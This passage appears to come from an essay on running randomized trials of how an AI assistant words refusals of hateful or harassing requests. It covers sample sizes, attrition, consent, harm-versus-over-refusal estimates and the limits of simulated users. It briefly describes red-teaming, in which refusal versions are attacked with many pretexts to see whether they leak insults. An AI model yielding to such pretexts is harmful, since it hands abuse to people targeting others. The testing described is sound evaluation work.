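1. Choose the eligible requests. These are clear requests to attack a group or humiliate a person. Leave out threats of violence and signs that the user may harm himself, which need their usual response, and unclear cases like the forum moderator's, where the assistant should ask about the purpose.
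2. Write the answers. Each begins with "I won't write that". One stops there, and the others add a correction, an appeal to empathy or a non-abusive alternative. Before the trial, staff try to trick every version into producing the content.
3. Assign each user to one answer at random when the first eligible request arrives, and keep them on it. If the software drew a new answer for each message, a pupil who rephrased his request three times might see three versions, and nobody could tell which had influenced him.
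4. Choose one main outcome in advance. The best would be whether the user obtained the text from any source within a week and used it. Everything else, including satisfaction with the assistant, is secondary.
5. Follow up after a week and after a month, using the assistant's records for everyone and surveys for those who agree to them.
6. Decide beforehand when to stop early.

Many requests contain no false claim, so the team should first separate out those that do and test corrections only on them. Otherwise it would be comparing corrections of claims about eczema with refusals to call somebody ugly, and any difference might come from the requests rather than the answers.

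Stopping rules matter because repeatedly checking a trial's results raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tests an ineffective answer at the 5% level five times during a trial, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. A common remedy is to stop early for success only if the p-value is below 0.001. An independent board should be able to stop the trial on weaker evidence if an answer seems to be driving more people to post abuse, because the people harmed by waiting are targets who never agreed to take part. The team should also withdraw any version found to leak content it was meant to withhold.

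### How many people it needs

Researchers usually test at the 5% level and plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. If the proportions in two groups are p₁ and p₂, then

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Together they make 7.85 when squared. For averages, such as belief on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is simpler:

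people per group = 2 × 7.85 ÷ (effect in SDs)².

For example, Gennaro and colleagues found deletion rates on Twitter of 5.1% with no reply, 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after an appeal to perspective. Detecting the difference between 5.1% and 8.7% requires 7.85 × (0.0484 + 0.0794) ÷ 0.036², or about 775 people in each group.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5.1% against 8.7% | about 775 |
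| 6.6% against 8.7% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 |

The second row is the relevant one for an assistant, which has to give some answer. The difference is a little over half as large as in the first row, but the trial needs more than three times as many people because the formula squares the difference. Gennaro and colleagues had 2,102 users across all their groups, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't detect a difference between the effects of the appeals and disapproval.

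These are minimum figures. Testing four answers on 2,500 people each takes 10,000 people. Four answers also make six pairs to compare, and a standard correction for making six comparisons raises the total to about 15,500. If only 73% of people answer the later survey, a team that wants 1,570 replies per group has to start with about 2,150 people in each. The developer of a popular assistant could probably recruit this many quickly. University researchers would struggle to, which is a good reason for developers to give them access.

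### People who leave and requests in the wrong pile

Some users will close the chat as soon as they read the answer, and analysing only those who stay can reverse the result. In the following example, with invented numbers, each answer goes to 1,000 people.

| | Correction | Plain refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 300 | 100 |
| Stay and ask again | 70 of 700 (10%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Get the text elsewhere, if half of those who leave do so | 150 | 50 |
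| Still pursue the text, out of 1,000 | 220 | 158 |

The correction looks better if the team counts only the people who stayed, but worse if it counts everyone. The team should therefore include every person it assigned, treat leaving as a separate outcome, and try to find out from a sample of leavers what they did next. If it can't, it should at least report how the result changes under the assumptions that none, half or all of the leavers got the text elsewhere.

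Software will also misclassify some requests. If a quarter of the requests it labels hateful come from moderators, historians and novelists, on whom the wording of the refusal has no effect, a true difference of 3.6 points among hateful requesters would shrink to 2.7 points overall, and the trial would need nearly 1.8 times as many people to detect it. Removing these users afterwards could bias the comparison. A historian who gets a friendly alternative may explain herself, while one who gets a bare refusal may just leave, so the team would recognise and remove more historians from one group than from the other. People who can't see which answer was given should decide whom to remove, based only on the original request.

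Errors in measuring the outcome also distort the results. If software catches 80% of the users who later make another hateful request and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, true rates of 10% and 15% will appear as 9.8% and 13.7%. In *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*, Herderich, Lasser and colleagues (2026) recommend setting the software's threshold by comparing its output with human labels, then using its known error rates to calculate more accurate confidence intervals. This works if the software has the same error rates in every group. It would fail if one answer taught people to disguise their insults, so human readers should also check a random sample from each group.

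### Consent, privacy and the people under attack

Companies often compare versions of a product without asking each user for consent. There is a reasonable case for doing so here if the trial uses only the assistant's own records, since every version is a refusal the company might have given anyway. An outside ethics board should still review the trial. The company needs specific consent to survey users or access their social media accounts.

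If the assistant asked for that consent straight after refusing to insult Maya, the pupil would know that someone was watching, and that might stop him more effectively than any of the answers. It is better to ask users beforehand, in general terms, whether they will take part in research on how the assistant replies, and to explain the details afterwards. Since the pupil is a minor, his parents would also have to agree in advance. A trial without minors would be simpler, but it might reveal little about bullying at school.

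The records are sensitive because people who asked for ethnic insults, including some who were only doing research, could lose their jobs if a list of their names leaked. The team should keep the type and date of each request instead of its text wherever it can, store names separately and delete them early. If a request reveals a credible plan to hurt someone, the team should remove the case from the trial and handle it through the company's normal emergency procedure. The consent form should mention this rule.

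Raters and other volunteers who read hateful material for the study also need protection. Schmidt and Koch warned their participants about the content during recruitment and again before each phase, and let them withdraw without giving a reason. However, their study had no formal ethics review, and a trial on people with hostile intentions would certainly need one.

Researchers shouldn't contact Maya to ask whether anyone insulted her, because the question would tell her that somebody had planned to. Instead, they could assign the answers by school rather than by user, in schools that already give pupils an assistant, and then survey all the pupils anonymously about bullying, as the KiVa trials did. This would measure what targets experience without singling anyone out. But few pupils would ask a school assistant for insults, so even a very good answer might barely change the average, and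 the team would need many schools to detect a difference.

### From a trial to an estimate of harm

A trial can show that one answer leads fewer people to get the text elsewhere. To decide whether that justifies its costs, a developer needs an estimate of harm:

harm averted by refusing = requests × chance of use × harm per use × (1 − substitution rate) − cost of wrongly refused requests.

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month an assistant refuses 9,000 hateful or harassing requests and, by mistake, 1,000 legitimate ones. If it had written the hateful or harassing texts, 30% would have reached a target, and each of those would have done 10 points of harm. Refusing could therefore prevent at most 9,000 × 0.3 × 10 = 27,000 points of harm. If 60% of the people who would have used the text get it another way, refusing prevents 10,800 points.

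Each wrongly refused request subtracts 3 points if the assistant gives no reason or alternative. It subtracts 2 points if the assistant gives a reason, because a moderator then knows what to explain, and 1 point if it offers an alternative she can use. The table shows the net harm averted in points, with writing the text counted as zero.

| Answer | 60% substitution for all | 70% for the alternative, 60% for the others | 95% for all |
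|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 7,800 | 7,800 | −1,650 |
| Refusal with a reason | 8,800 | 8,800 | −650 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 9,800 | 7,100 | 350 |

When substitution is the same for every answer, the alternative ranks first because it treats people with decent purposes best. It drops to last place if it raises substitution to 70%, which could happen if requesters took the polite version to another model and asked for something nastier. With these numbers, an increase of just over 7 percentage points in substitution would cancel the alternative's advantage over a bare refusal. The ranking therefore depends on how each answer affects substitution, which nobody has measured. Detecting a difference of this size around 60% would take only about 660 people per group, fewer than for any row of the earlier table, provided that the team could observe substitution at all.

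The last column covers requests such as a one-line insult, which almost anyone can write unaided. Refusing these requests prevents so little harm that wrongly refusing moderators can do more. This doesn't mean the assistant should write the insult, because the formula leaves out both the effect a refusal may have on what the requester considers acceptable and the view that taking part in cruelty is wrong even if it would happen anyway. But the result does suggest putting more effort into recognising legitimate requests.

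The formula also holds only if the replacement is as harmful as the original. If the pupil's own comment is half as cruel as the one the assistant would have written, refusing prevents half the harm even when he writes his own. At 60% substitution, the harm prevented would rise from 10,800 points to 18,900. An average of 10 points per use may also combine thousands of harmless jokes with one campaign that drives a child out of school. Developers should do the calculation separately for insults, recruitment leaflets and mass harassment, since all the terms differ between them.

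### Simulated users

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by having a language model play the requester. A simulated user costs little, doesn't need to consent and has no real victim. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) reports that toxic simulated users behaved believably when compared with real data. But a simulated bully that insults people convincingly may still react unrealistically to a refusal.

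Huang tested the reactions by giving simulators the same conversations that real people had continued. Real users pushed back more than twice as often after a challenge as after an endorsement. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly disputed the assistant's facts, even when the assistant was agreeing with the user Luna was playing. In 20 sampled conversations of that kind, Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten, and no real user did. Using Luna to simulate a bigot would probably make corrections look far more effective than they are, because the model already has the correct facts.

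Other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did better at distinguishing between challenge and endorsement, which they did about as much as real people. But they did worse in that they argued too often, with Sonnet disputing half of all challenges. So a developer can't assume that a simulator is good or bad in general.

Simulated users also lose interest less often than real ones. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped each conversation at several points and had a simulator write the customer's next message. It imitated the eventual buyers almost perfectly. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, but simulated non-buyers did so in only 13.5% and spent much more time weighing up the offer. Telling the simulator that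 it could lose interest mostly moved the error to its imitations of buyers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, likewise found the simulators too cooperative. This is a serious fault here because a trial needs to count requesters who say "not interested" and open another assistant.

Making the simulation more lifelike may not make its estimates of effects more accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in experiments with 11 messages about climate change. Across countries, the correlation between how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones and how accurately they reproduced the messages' effects was only 0.10. The prompt that made individual answers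 most realistic made the estimated effects worse in eight cases out of nine. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones might do better, but a simulator can still get the average answer in both groups right to within a few points and get a small difference between them badly wrong.

The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Among real participants, belief and action were barely related (a correlation of 0.11), but in GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39. A simulator with the same fault would tend to predict that a pupil who learns that eczema isn't contagious will leave Maya alone.

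Experiments on simulated users have a subtler problem. Real people remain the same people whichever answer they are randomly assigned, but a language model bases the person it plays on the whole conversation, including the assistant's answer. If that answer is gentle, the model may play a gentler person. The answer would then seem to work because it had changed who was being simulated from the start. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) analyses this kind of confounding and concludes that such an experiment is an observational study, despite the random assignment.

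Validation would have to test whether the simulator reproduces differences between answers, not whether its messages sound natural. A developer could start with a small trial that compares two answers on real users, then give the simulator the same conversations up to the same point, as Huang and Chen did. The simulator should show the same difference between the answers as the trial in how many people rephrase, argue and leave. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a larger check of this kind, in which researchers simulated 70 survey experiments with known results. Hardly any such results exist yet for hateful requests, and the older Twitter experiments may be in the models' training data.

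In the harder test, the simulator must predict the effect of a third answer before the developer tries it on people. Until a simulator passes, it is best used to prepare for the real trial. The developer can have it challenge each version of the refusal a thousand times, with a different pretext each time, to check whether the assistant ever produces the insult.
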